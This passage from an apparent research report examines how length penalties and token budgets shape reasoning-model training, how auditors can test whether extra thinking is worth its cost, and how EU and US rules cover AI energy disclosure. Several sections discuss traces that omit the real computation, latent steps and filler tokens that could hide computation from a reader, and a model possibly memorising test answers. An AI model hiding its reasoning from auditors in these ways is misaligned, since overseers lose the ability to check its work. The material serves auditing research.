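*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses the group differently. It penalizes attempts only near the maximum length, and it multiplies the penalty for correct attempts by the share of attempts in the group that succeed. If 2 of 16 attempts solve a problem, those two receive one-eighth of the full penalty. Wrong attempts receive the full penalty.

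### Charging only correct answers

Lee and colleagues also tested a reward that gives a bonus for brevity to correct answers and ignores the length of wrong ones:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × [1 + 0.3 × (1 − length / maximum length)]

Two training runs used different random starting points. One ended at 84.4% on MATH-500 with 2,255 tokens, and the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens.

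The paper's solution, ACOER, keeps the correct-only rule and adds two safeguards. It measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers, so the bonus doesn't keep growing as answers get shorter. During training, it also raises the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy drops by 2 points or more. The trained model reached 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, 62% fewer than the original model used for almost the same accuracy. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, though, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%.

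Some of that saving didn't need a penalty. Training the same model on accuracy alone cut its average length to 4,091 tokens with no loss of accuracy. That accounts for about 43% of ACOER's reduction, so comparisons that show only the model before and after training can overstate the penalty's effect.

Penalizing compute only on correct answers also gives up part of the basic objective. Training then doesn't push the model to stop early on problems it can't solve, where further thinking is least useful.

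### Hard token budgets

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement*, trained a model to solve three problems in a single output of at most 5,120 tokens. They rewarded it for the share it got right and for putting the answers in the required format, but did not penalize it for each token used. If the model used 4,000 tokens on the first problem, it had 1,120 left for the other two.

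The models still used fewer tokens when they later worked on one problem at a time. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored higher on all five maths tests while using 16–32% fewer tokens. On MATH-500, it went from 97.0% with 5,136 tokens to 97.4% with 3,713. Its largest gain was on the AIME 2025 competition, where it rose from 70.0% to 83.3%, a difference of four problems out of 30.

The smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, used 40–63% fewer tokens but lost accuracy on two of the five tests, contrary to the paper's claim that accuracy was consistently maintained or improved. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 91.4% to 87.6%, or 19 problems out of 500.

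### Rewards based on the value of computation

All of these designs reward the final result. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, tried to reward the improvement that thinking brings, which is closer to the value of computation:

reward = log(probability of the right answer with the trace) − log(probability without it) − γ × length

Here γ corresponds to λ and is set to 0.1, so seven extra tokens are worthwhile only if they roughly double the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

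The model wrote four traces for each question, and the researchers trained it on the traces that scored above average, repeating this five times. They compared this method with STaR, an earlier one that keeps any trace leading to a correct answer. On a mix of science, common-sense, maths and logic questions, Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.5% accuracy using 146 tokens with the new method, and 61.9% using 215 tokens with STaR. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error. With a smaller Llama model, traces were up to 50% shorter on questions the model could already answer without thinking than on the others.

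The comparison with not thinking matters less than one might expect from the formula, because the probability without a trace is the same for all four traces and cancels out when the method compares each score with the question's average. The remaining score combines a length penalty with a finer measure of success than right or wrong. The method still shortens traces on easy questions, because the traces all do about equally well on them and length determines which ones score best.

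### Why the results conflict

Yang and colleagues also trained their model with an explicit length penalty, and its accuracy fell to zero. They concluded that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties. Gurung and colleagues got good results from a penalty of the same form, and the size of the penalty doesn't explain the difference in results. The table gives each penalty as the amount deducted for using the full maximum length, with a fully correct response worth 1.

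| Experiment | Cost of full length | Are wrong answers charged? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, accuracy weight 2 | 0.5 | Yes | Accuracy fell to zero |
| Yang and colleagues, accuracy weight 5 | 0.2 | Yes | Accuracy fell to zero |
| Lee and colleagues, flat penalty | 0.3 | Yes | 88.8% fell to 68.0% |
| Lee and colleagues, correct only | 0.3 | No | One of two runs collapsed |
| Gurung and colleagues | 0.5 | Yes | 88.7% rose to 91.9% |

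Differences between the tasks explain more. The plot-hole model answers in one word, and a guess is right about half the time. Its trace had already shrunk to 115 tokens before the penalty was applied, and cutting it did no harm. If the maximum was 2,048 tokens, the penalty on the whole trace was less than 0.03.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for writing a response of the maximum length was half the reward for solving all three problems. Writing that much therefore gave a net gain only if the model solved more than half of them, or more than a fifth with the higher accuracy weight. Before this training, the smaller model solved between 20% and 55% of problems on three of the tests when it got three at once, so writing almost nothing may have earned it more reward than trying. If so, the collapse was close to the behavior the reward favored, and a smaller penalty might have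 avoided it.

Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to penalizing the length of wrong answers. If every attempt in a group is wrong and length doesn't count, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. If length does count, it is the only source of difference between the rewards. For example, if two wrong attempts use 2,000 and 2,100 tokens and the penalty is 0.01 for the full 8,192, their rewards differ by about 0.0001. Dividing by the standard deviation still gives them advantages of +1 and −1, the same as if one had been right. Training then pushes the model towards shorter traces on problems it hasn't learned to solve. All eight methods in the study that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of six others.

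I find the core of this explanation convincing, but the paper's evidence for it is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues write that the advantages can grow without limit, but the division keeps them bounded. In a group of two, they are always +1 and −1. The division removes the size of the penalty. The formula printed for their runs with small penalties also gives short wrong answers a larger penalty than long ones, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Unless that is a misprint, those runs don't support it.

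L1-Exact also penalizes wrong answers, at 0.3 per thousand tokens, about eight times the rate in Lee and colleagues' flat penalty, yet it stayed stable for 700 steps. Its penalty applies to the distance from a target length, so shrinking responses to nothing doesn't improve the reward. The danger seems to come from combining a reward that always favors shorter responses, even wrong ones, with a task that needs real reasoning.

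Trace length can also change sharply without a penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), ordinary GRPO shrank the traces to almost nothing. With a different reward, which also scored the reasoning steps, the traces kept growing until the researchers added a length penalty. Whether a penalty is harmful or necessary may therefore depend on the training setup.

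### Whether shorter traces are less informative

An auditor may learn less from reading a short trace than a long one. The clearest evidence comes from the shopping model trained with the flat penalty, when its trace had shrunk to about one token. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11 points, but replacing it with a shuffled one made almost no difference. The token marked where the answer should begin and carried no reasoning.

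Milder shortening may remove mostly repetition. Yang and colleagues compared traces from before and after training and found that the trained model dropped loops of "wait" and repeated checks but kept the mathematical steps. In one case, the original model's output ran to 32,677 tokens and degenerated into stray digits, while the trained model solved the problem in 2,692. The researchers chose these examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

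Shortening a model's reasoning may remove some useful checking. Aggarwal and Welleck found that words associated with self-correction and verification appeared about half as often in 512-token outputs as in 4,096-token ones. Lee and colleagues warn that shortening traces could reduce transparency and that concise outputs can hide brittle reasoning.

Rerunning the model on a short trace also gives an auditor less evidence. Token-DiFR needed about 300 tokens to detect a compressed model reliably, so an auditor would have to combine many 17-token traces to reach the same confidence.

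### What a declared compute price gives an auditor

If a provider declares that it trained a model with a penalty of λ = 0.05 per thousand tokens, an auditor can test whether, on problems like those in training, the model usually stops when another thousand tokens would add less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Without a declared penalty, the auditor could object that a trace seemed long, but the provider could always reply that it valued accuracy more.

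The declaration doesn't prove that the deployed model makes this trade-off. Lee and colleagues' flat penalty had a stated weight, but training still drove the model past the point where its reward was highest. GRPO can also make the penalty weight irrelevant when every attempt in a group is right. Only length then separates the attempts, so a λ of 0.01 pushes towards brevity exactly as hard as a λ of 0.3. Two providers could therefore declare very different weights and apply the same pressure on easy problems.

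A developer may not have a single compute penalty to declare. ACOER changes its bonus throughout training, and one version of the shopping model's reward raises λ when traces run over budget and lowers it when they don't. With a hard budget, the penalty is implicit and depends on which problems share the output. Other stages of training matter too. Naver also trained its model on human preferences, with a reward that scored the answer but not the trace.

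A useful declaration would therefore include the whole reward formula, the maximum length, the treatment of wrong answers, any schedule for λ and the kinds of problems used. Even after declaring all this, the provider could deploy a different version or add a hidden instruction to think longer. A rerun can confirm which weights produced a trace, but not which reward was used to train them.

Summary scores can also mislead an auditor. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, a survey of this research by Zhu and Li (2025), lists one that divides squared accuracy by the average number of tokens. By that measure, Lee and colleagues' collapsed model, with 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens, scores more than twice as high as ACOER.

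### Paying for tokens rather than compute

Nearly all of these rewards penalize token use. Token count is a reasonable proxy for compute while a single model is being trained, but it becomes less accurate for long traces because attention takes more compute per token as the trace grows.

A token penalty also encourages a model or its developer to move work where the penalty doesn't count it. LiteReason replaces some written reasoning steps with internal ones that produce no text, and Gurung and colleagues estimate that each internal step uses about 8% more compute than an ordinary token. A penalty on text alone would not count these steps. Extra attempts run in parallel would also go uncounted if the reward considers only the attempt that the provider returns.

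The shopping model's developers set separate limits for reasoning tokens, response time and memory, because different changes affect each one. For example, compressing a model's weights saves memory but doesn't reduce the number of tokens. If a provider declared a penalty per token, an auditor would have to work out the penalty per operation.

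## Testing whether longer thinking is worth its cost

An auditor can test whether extra thinking improves a model's answers even if the provider declares nothing about training. The most direct test is to cut the reasoning trace at several points, force an answer at each, and record how accuracy grows with length. The auditor can also change the effort setting, the difficulty or the stakes, and measure how the trace's length changes.

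### Why length doesn't reveal the compute price

Two hypothetical models both stop after 4,000 tokens. The first predicts that its accuracy after t thousand tokens will be 0.9 − 0.5e^(−t/2), and the second predicts 0.9 − 0.5e^(−t/4). Both curves start at 40% and approach 90%, but the first rises faster.

A model that weighs gains against costs stops when the rate of improvement falls to its compute price, λ. That rate is the slope of the curve:

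first model: 0.25e^(−t/2), or about 0.034 per thousand tokens at t = 4

second model: 0.125e^(−t/4), or about 0.046 per thousand tokens at t = 4

The traces are equally long, but the second model requires 36% more benefit per unit of compute to keep thinking. With the first model's threshold, it would have continued to about 5,200 tokens.

An auditor could tell the two models apart by changing the penalty for using tokens. Suppose the auditor tells both models that every thousand tokens now carries a further penalty of 3.4 percentage points, and both add this to the penalty they already apply. The first would stop at about 2,600 tokens and the second at about 1,800.

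The curves in this example are the models' expectations, which may be wrong. If an auditor finds that the last thousand tokens added nothing, the model may put very little weight on saving compute, or it may have expected an improvement that didn't come. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, makes the related point that a model and a person could expect the same gain from another step and still value it differently.

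### Cutting the trace short

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, ran the truncation test on six open-weight reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters, using maths problems. Every 512 tokens, they copied the run, closed the copy's reasoning and asked it for an answer, while the original run continued. At each cut, the value of computation from the first section becomes

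chance that the final answer is right − chance that the current answer is right − λ × expected extra tokens

Deciding whether a model should keep thinking requires estimating both the chance that its current answer is right and the chance that its final answer will be. Suppose two traces each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. The model should stop in the first case and continue in the second, but a tool that predicts only the final result would treat them alike.

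*MetaCtrl* (2026) uses the same comparison to define two errors. Overthinking is continuing when the expected gain no longer justifies the extra compute, and underthinking is stopping when the gain would still justify it.

Averages over many traces can make overthinking look more harmful than it is. Suppose three of four traces have the right answer after 2,000 tokens, and two of those three then finish. Accuracy among the traces still running falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 20.0 points over that range, but removing the finished traces, most of which were right, lowered the average by 24.4 points.

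*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reported that extra reasoning becomes harmful at long budgets and that models abandon correct answers. Part of its evidence comes from tracking individual answers as they change, and early finishers can't explain those changes. Zhou and colleagues measured how often such changes happen in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by continuing four times from each of 379 points where it already had the right answer. Accuracy dropped by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the starting points all four continuations kept the right answer.

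Underthinking was the bigger problem in these tests. The 20-point improvement was about 10 points per thousand tokens, so continuing those traces was worthwhile if the required gain was 5 points per thousand. The 4,096-token cap still cut off 37% of the 7-billion-parameter model's traces.

Many of the tokens were also wasted. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop each trace at its best point, they saved 39% of the tokens and gained about 2 points of accuracy. But a real service doesn't know the correct answers, and none of the 44 practical stopping rules they tried on the smaller model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. A rule based on agreement between successive answers cut the average from 2,808 tokens to 1,625, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 65.5%. The rule loses about 10 points of accuracy per thousand tokens saved, so it makes sense only if saving a thousand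 tokens is worth more than that.

Zhu and Li's survey describes a simpler measure of waste, based on the share of a trace's tokens that the model has used when it first reaches the right answer. This measure counts all later checking as waste, even though the model has no answer key to check against. Later checking can fix mistakes. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into 90 traces that had already reached the right answer. When the model was made to answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32% of the time, but when it was allowed to continue, it was right 94% of the time.

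### Answers settled before the trace ends

Some models seem to settle on an answer long before they write it down. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its reasoning trace. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The second is to make the model answer early, and the third is to have another language model read the partial trace and report whether it has reached a conclusion.

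On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the reader could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1. The difference between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

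In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident at the start and never fell below that level. In one trace, the model went through all four options three times and the probe's confidence did not change. Stopping once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80% confidence saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

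The 215 traces are easier to call wasteful in hindsight than in advance. If an answer has a 90% chance of being right and a check would correct half of the errors, the check adds 5 points on average, even though it usually changes nothing. If we subtract 5 points for every thousand tokens used, a check is worthwhile when it takes fewer than 1,000 tokens.

An auditor who reads "wait, let me check" in a trace can't tell from the text whether that check affected the answer. Boppana and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models gave plausible reasons that left out the real cause of an answer. In their own results, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations were less than half as common per step in the highly confident traces as in the others, so these passages do tend to accompany real uncertainty. But they didn't reliably occur near the moments when the probe's prediction changed.

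### Changing the effort setting

Customers can't cut a hidden trace at a chosen point, but many services let them turn thinking off or change the effort setting. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.0% with thinking off, using an average of 1,943 tokens, and 77.1% with thinking on, using 8,728.

The gain averages 3.6 points per thousand extra tokens. If every thousand tokens must add 5 points to be worthwhile, the extra 6,785 tokens would need to add 34 points, but they add only 24. A shorter trace might still be worthwhile, because the first few thousand tokens may have brought most of the gain, but two measurements aren't enough to tell where the model should have stopped.

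Effort settings provide more data points, but their effect varies by model. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two sizes of GPT-OSS at low, medium and high effort on six reasoning tasks. The length of arithmetic traces hardly changed, and they concluded that the setting acts as an upper limit. The setting had a much larger effect on GPT-5, a closed model from 2025. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, in one decision task, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium.

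An auditor has to check the token counts before interpreting accuracy, because flat accuracy may mean that the extra thinking didn't help or that the higher effort setting added very little of it. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found no significant change in performance at higher effort on two tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs. It attributes the harm from long reasoning elsewhere to more complex tasks.

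Chance variation makes small effects hard to measure. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeats each combination of model, method and test 30 times, because the results overlap so much that a single run of each can reverse a ranking. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) measured the variation in a commercial service by running Claude Sonnet 5 on each of the 30 problems from the AIME 2026 maths competition, five times with effort set to "high" and five times with no effort setting. These should be equivalent, since the default is high according to Anthropic's documentation.

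The explicit setting cost 8.0 cents per call and the default 7.0, a difference with a 95% interval of 0.2 to 2.0 cents. The explicit setting gave 139 correct answers out of 150, and the default 137. Chance could still explain the difference in cost, and so could the order of the calls, since Moon always queued the explicit-high request first. An auditor who sees a 15% cost difference between two different effort settings should remember that two supposedly identical settings differed by the same amount.

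The accuracy difference was 1.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +4.7. Narrowing the interval to about ±1 point would take roughly 400 problems instead of 30. Cost estimates also need large samples, because a few calls are very expensive. With effort explicitly set to high, the most expensive call cost 14 times the median.

The problems also have to be new, because a test with familiar problems would make thinking look less useful than it is. In an earlier trial, Sonnet at low effort answered two AIME 2025 problems with about 10 output tokens each, while the problems in the same positions in the 2026 competition took 755 and 1,627. Moon treats this as a sign that the model may have memorized the older answers.

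### Changing the difficulty and the stakes

Models generally think longer about harder problems. *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, found that average token use rises roughly exponentially with difficulty. But a model guided by a compute price should also think longer when a right answer is worth more, and stop sooner when it needs the tokens for something else.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested this with exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths problems. Each problem had a visible point value, and the model had one token budget for the whole exam. The researchers tested five older open-weight models and two versions of DeepSeek-V4, a 2026 model. They split each trace by problem and calculated how strongly the number of tokens used on a problem correlated with its position, difficulty and point value.

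| Correlation with tokens spent | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Greater difficulty | +0.33 | +0.26 | +0.11 |
| Higher point value | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the problems in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the hardest, least valuable problems came first than when the easy, valuable ones did. About a third of all tokens went to problems that the same model had failed when given each one alone with up to 40,960 tokens. In the 20-problem exams, every model would have scored higher if the researchers had split the token budget equally and asked each problem separately.

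Telling the models to plan helped them reach more problems but didn't make them use more tokens on the problems worth more points. For the five older models, the correlation between token use and point value in the longest exams fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

However, the exams test both whether a model responds to the points and whether it can keep track of how many tokens it has used. The L1 model in the previous section shows that models can learn to track their token use through training. An auditor could remove tracking from the test by asking one question per request and repeating it with only the stated value or token price changed. If the length still didn't change, poor budgeting wouldn't explain it.

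### Trace length and human thinking time

People also spend longer on harder problems. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes an experiment in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems of seven types, from arithmetic to visual puzzles. Problems that took people longer also led to longer traces. According to Hu and Wang, the correlation between people's response times and DeepSeek-R1's trace lengths averaged 0.57 within each problem type and was 0.97 when comparing the averages for the seven types.

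Part of the correlation between trace length and human response time can come from question length, since long questions take longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), question length correlated with human response time at 0.67. After the researchers removed the effect of question length, the link between trace length and response time remained highly significant for GPT-OSS-120B. Hu and Wang also compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums with two or three numbers, and the harder version led to longer traces in 47 of 48 comparisons.

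These results show that trace length increases with difficulty, but they can't show whether a model thinks too much. The studies use logarithms of time and tokens, so if a provider tripled the length of every trace, the correlation would not change.

People and models also differ in how the length of their failed attempts compares with that of their successful ones. Wang reanalysed de Varda and colleagues' data and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the visual puzzles, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. On a third type of problem, which tested relations between objects, successful attempts were longer for both groups when Wang analysed them separately. Each model tried each problem only once, so the data can't show how one model's successes and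 failures differ on the same problem.

### Computation without readable tokens

The LiteReason method of Gurung and colleagues, from the previous section, lets a model do some of its thinking without writing words, which is called latent reasoning. The model writes a tag containing a number, such as 5. For that many steps, it feeds a list of numbers back into itself instead of choosing a word, before returning to ordinary text. This made the final traces 77–92% shorter. A reader can see the tag and the number of steps, but not what happened in them.

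Token counts can also overstate how much compute a model uses. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports running time instead of tokens, because a small added module generates its thinking tokens much faster than the full model would. An auditor comparing such a model with an ordinary one should therefore plot accuracy against time or arithmetic operations.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, give a reader no information, but the model makes a full pass through its network for each one and could use that pass for hidden computation. An auditor can test this by deleting or shuffling the filler and checking whether accuracy changes. In the previous section's example, the shopping model's developers ran such a test on its one remaining trace token and found that the model needed a token there, but that the token's content didn't matter.

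Even ordinary traces may leave out much of the computation. De Varda told MIT News that traces often contain errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right, which suggests to him that the actual computation happens in a form other than language.

### What access each test needs

| Test | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Turning thinking off or changing the effort setting | An ordinary interface, if the service offers the control |
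| Repeating a request | An ordinary interface |
| Changing difficulty, stakes or a stated token price | An ordinary interface with one question per request; the trace, to divide tokens among several questions |
| Comparing length with human response time | An ordinary interface and a set of human timings |
| Finding where the right answer first appears | The raw trace |
| Forcing answers at set points | Control over the reasoning, through open weights or the provider's help |
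| Deleting or shuffling filler | The same control over the reasoning |
| Probing internal states or counting latent steps | The weights, or access to the running model's internal numbers |

For closed models, the tests that use an ordinary interface depend on the provider's token count. If the provider inflated every count by half, the gain per thousand tokens would look a third smaller than it was. An auditor could then conclude that the model thinks too long when the provider's billing is false.

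An output cap isn't a good substitute for forced answers, because a request that reaches the cap may return no answer. The auditor would have to count that request as wrong, even if the model had the right answer several thousand tokens earlier.

### Decisions and habits

An auditor who infers from behaviour how much benefit a model requires before using more compute has to assume that the model stops because it expects too little from continuing. The model might instead follow a habit from training, writing long traces for questions that look hard and short ones for the rest. Vankov and colleagues, whose critique Hu and Wang discuss, found that GPT-OSS-120B wrote lengthy traces even for "2 + 2 = ?". Zhu and Li cite studies in which models trained with reinforcement learning often kept reasoning after an instruction to answer directly, while models trained on worked examples followed it.

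Hu and Wang suggest that training fixes how a model distributes its tokens and that the effort setting hardly changes this. The distribution could still reflect a trade-off between benefit and compute, because the developer's reward may have balanced the two during training. The model would then act as if it were weighing benefit against compute on familiar kinds of problems, without estimating the value of another step when it answers. In that case, the inferred λ would describe the trade-off made in training and might not apply to other tasks.

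To test whether a model adjusts its thinking to the benefit and cost or thinks at a habitual length, an auditor has to vary how much a problem is worth and the price of tokens without changing how hard the problem looks. If the model adjusts, its trace should get longer when the problem is worth more and shorter when tokens cost more, whereas a habitual length should stay the same in both cases. The results of Fan and colleagues fit the habit explanation better, at least for the seven models they tested, none of which was among the strongest closed models.

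Long failed attempts are harder to interpret. A model may keep going out of habit, or because the chance of a breakthrough still justifies the extra compute. Wang proposes randomly assigning different token budgets to repeated runs of the same problem. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, persistence would be worthwhile on average even though many long attempts failed. If accuracy levelled off while the traces grew, the extra tokens would be wasted. This test would measure how much longer thinking improves accuracy, but it might not show whether the model decided to continue, because a well-trained habit could produce the same curve.

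Researchers could get more conclusive evidence by looking for a signal inside the model that predicts the gain from continuing, then altering it to see whether the model stops sooner or later. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicts the model's answer, not the gain from continuing. The model kept writing even in their most confident DeepSeek-R1 traces, so confidence alone didn't make it stop.

An auditor checking for waste doesn't need to know whether a model weighs accuracy against compute or reasons at length out of habit, because tokens that add no accuracy are worth nothing to the customer either way. The answer does affect how far a test result generalises. If the model makes the same trade-off between accuracy and compute on every kind of work, a test on maths also gives some evidence about contract law. If length is a habit, the auditor has to test each kind of work separately.

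## Disclosure rules and the standing of auditors

Almost every check in the previous sections needs something that only the provider has, such as logs, weights or access to a power cable. A government can compel companies to provide it. But the main reporting rules so far in the EU, California and the US Congress cover whole models, data centers or companies, so an outsider couldn't use them to check whether the charge for a single request was right.

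| Rule | Who reports | What | Level | To whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Providers of general-purpose models | Training energy, and computation for a sample task | Model | EU and national authorities, on request | The same authorities |
| California's climate disclosure law, in force | Large companies | Greenhouse gas emissions | Company | The state, for publication | Outside assurance firms |
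| AI Environmental Impacts Act, proposed | Operators of AI data centers above 50 megawatts | Energy, water, pollution and waste | Facility | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | The EPA |

### How far the AI Act reaches into inference

The AI Act requires companies to document the general-purpose models they offer in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the computing resources used for training and the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know its model's energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses a systemic risk.

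The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025), a voluntary code that many providers follow, includes a form for meeting these duties. Providers enter their training energy in megawatt-hours. For inference, they enter only the number of operations needed for a sample task, with a description of the task and the hardware.

The examples on the form are 5.1 × 10^17 operations and a task of generating 100,000 tokens, which works out to 5.1 × 10^12 operations per token. Such a model would have about 2.5 trillion active parameters by the first section's rule of two operations per parameter. Having both figures would be useful to an auditor because outsiders usually can't convert a closed model's token count into operations.

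But the figure doesn't reflect how many tokens customers are billed for. A model that writes 1,000 tokens per question could have the same entry on the form as one that writes 20,000. The provider also chooses the sample task, and could keep the operations per token low by choosing one with a short prompt.

The form leaves out inference energy because, according to a footnote, this part of a model's energy consumption depends on more than the model. That is a fair reason to excuse developers that release weights for others to run, but a weak one for Google, which runs Gemini in its own data centers and has already published an energy figure per prompt. *AI, Climate, and Transparency* proposes interpreting the Act to cover inference energy, with public reports of the total energy used by servers. Those totals would provide the energy figure needed to compare a facility's energy use with its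 billed tokens.

Two other entries on the form are relevant to reasoning models. In one, providers describe what they designed the model to optimize for, which would be a natural place to declare a length penalty. But the form requires only a general description, with about 400 words recommended for the whole training process, so a provider could easily leave out the reward formula. In the other, providers give evidence of the model's authenticity, where available. For model files this could be a hash, but for an online service a web address is enough, so the provider doesn't have to commit to particular weights.

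The European AI Office, which supervises these models, sees the completed form only on request. The Office must give a legal basis, ask only for what is strictly necessary and keep the answers confidential. Companies that build products on a model and pay for its tokens receive neither the energy figure nor the inference figure.

The code also doesn't require anyone outside the company to measure the energy. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, notes that verifying training energy is hard because it often depends on trusting the developer's data.

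### The dispute over missing energy data

A provider may enter "N/A" for training energy if it lacks critical information from the company that supplied its computing or hardware. The Green Software Foundation, an industry body, calls this a loophole. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued in a complaint that allowing this violates the AI Act (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission said it could judge the code only as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

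The European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions but cannot order them to change, opened an inquiry in February 2026. She closed it in October and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

I suspect that the exemption matters less than the dispute suggests. The form has a separate entry for the number of days of chip time used in training, and one of its examples is 200,000 days on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 draws about 1.6 kilowatts with its share of the server and cooling, going by the figure of 26 kilowatts for 16 chips in the section on power. The AI Office could therefore estimate the training energy itself:

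200,000 days × 24 hours × 1.6 kilowatts ≈ 7,700 megawatt-hours

It couldn't do the same for inference, because the form has no entry for the chip time spent on serving customers.

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the EU adopted in June, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency duties.

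### Standards for measuring the energy

The EU has no official method yet for measuring a model's energy use. In a 2026 consultation, the Commission asked companies what data they could obtain on energy use in training and inference (Digital Watch's *Consultation opens on measuring AI energy consumption and emissions in the EU*). The Commission will use the answers to develop a measurement framework and perhaps an energy label for AI, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The AI Act also calls for technical standards on energy-efficient development, and the French regulator Arcep (2025) has suggested that these include a common way to measure environmental impact.

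The EU has moved faster on rules for data center buildings. In September 2026 it published the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres*. The scheme grades larger data centers from A to G on energy and water efficiency, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The grades don't cover what the machines compute, so a building with efficient cooling could earn a good grade even if its machines generated only filler.

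### California's emissions reports and the federal bill

California requires large companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions, as Fowler and colleagues mention. The rule applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

Emissions are a poor measure of compute because they depend on the source of the electricity. The data center in the earlier example used 240 megawatt-hours a day. At the Texas figure from the section on energy, 333 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 80 tonnes. If the company moved the same work to a grid that emits a tenth as much per kilowatt-hour, it would report 8 tonnes for the same number of tokens. A company-wide total also includes emissions from offices, deliveries and other activities unrelated to AI.

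The federal bill comes closer to what an auditor needs. Senator Ed Markey and four colleagues introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on June 9, 2026. (Fowler and colleagues date the bill to March.) The Senate referred it to a committee, and it isn't law. Each year, operators would report their electricity use, including power they generate on site. The 50-megawatt threshold would exempt the 10-megawatt data center in the example, unless it was part of a larger site.

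Two of the quantities in the bill could help check token counts if the EPA defined them well. One is performance per watt. If the EPA defined performance as output tokens per second, and a site reported using 500,000 megawatt-hours in a year and generating an average of 1,500 tokens per watt-hour, the site would have generated about 750 trillion tokens. The company shouldn't have billed customers for more output tokens than that from the site.

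The other quantity is "carbon intensity per task". The bill doesn't define "task", so a greeting and an hour of work by an agent could each count as one. As with energy per prompt, the figure would be more useful if operators reported it separately for short and long traces.

The bill would also require operators to give enough detail for the EPA to verify their reports. According to Senator Markey's office (2026), the sponsors want measurement standards from a group of experts convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and fines for companies that fail to comply. But the penalty in the bill applies only when a company has submitted no report within six months of the due date. If a report is incomplete or inaccurate, the EPA would seek corrective action.

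### New rules for outside auditors

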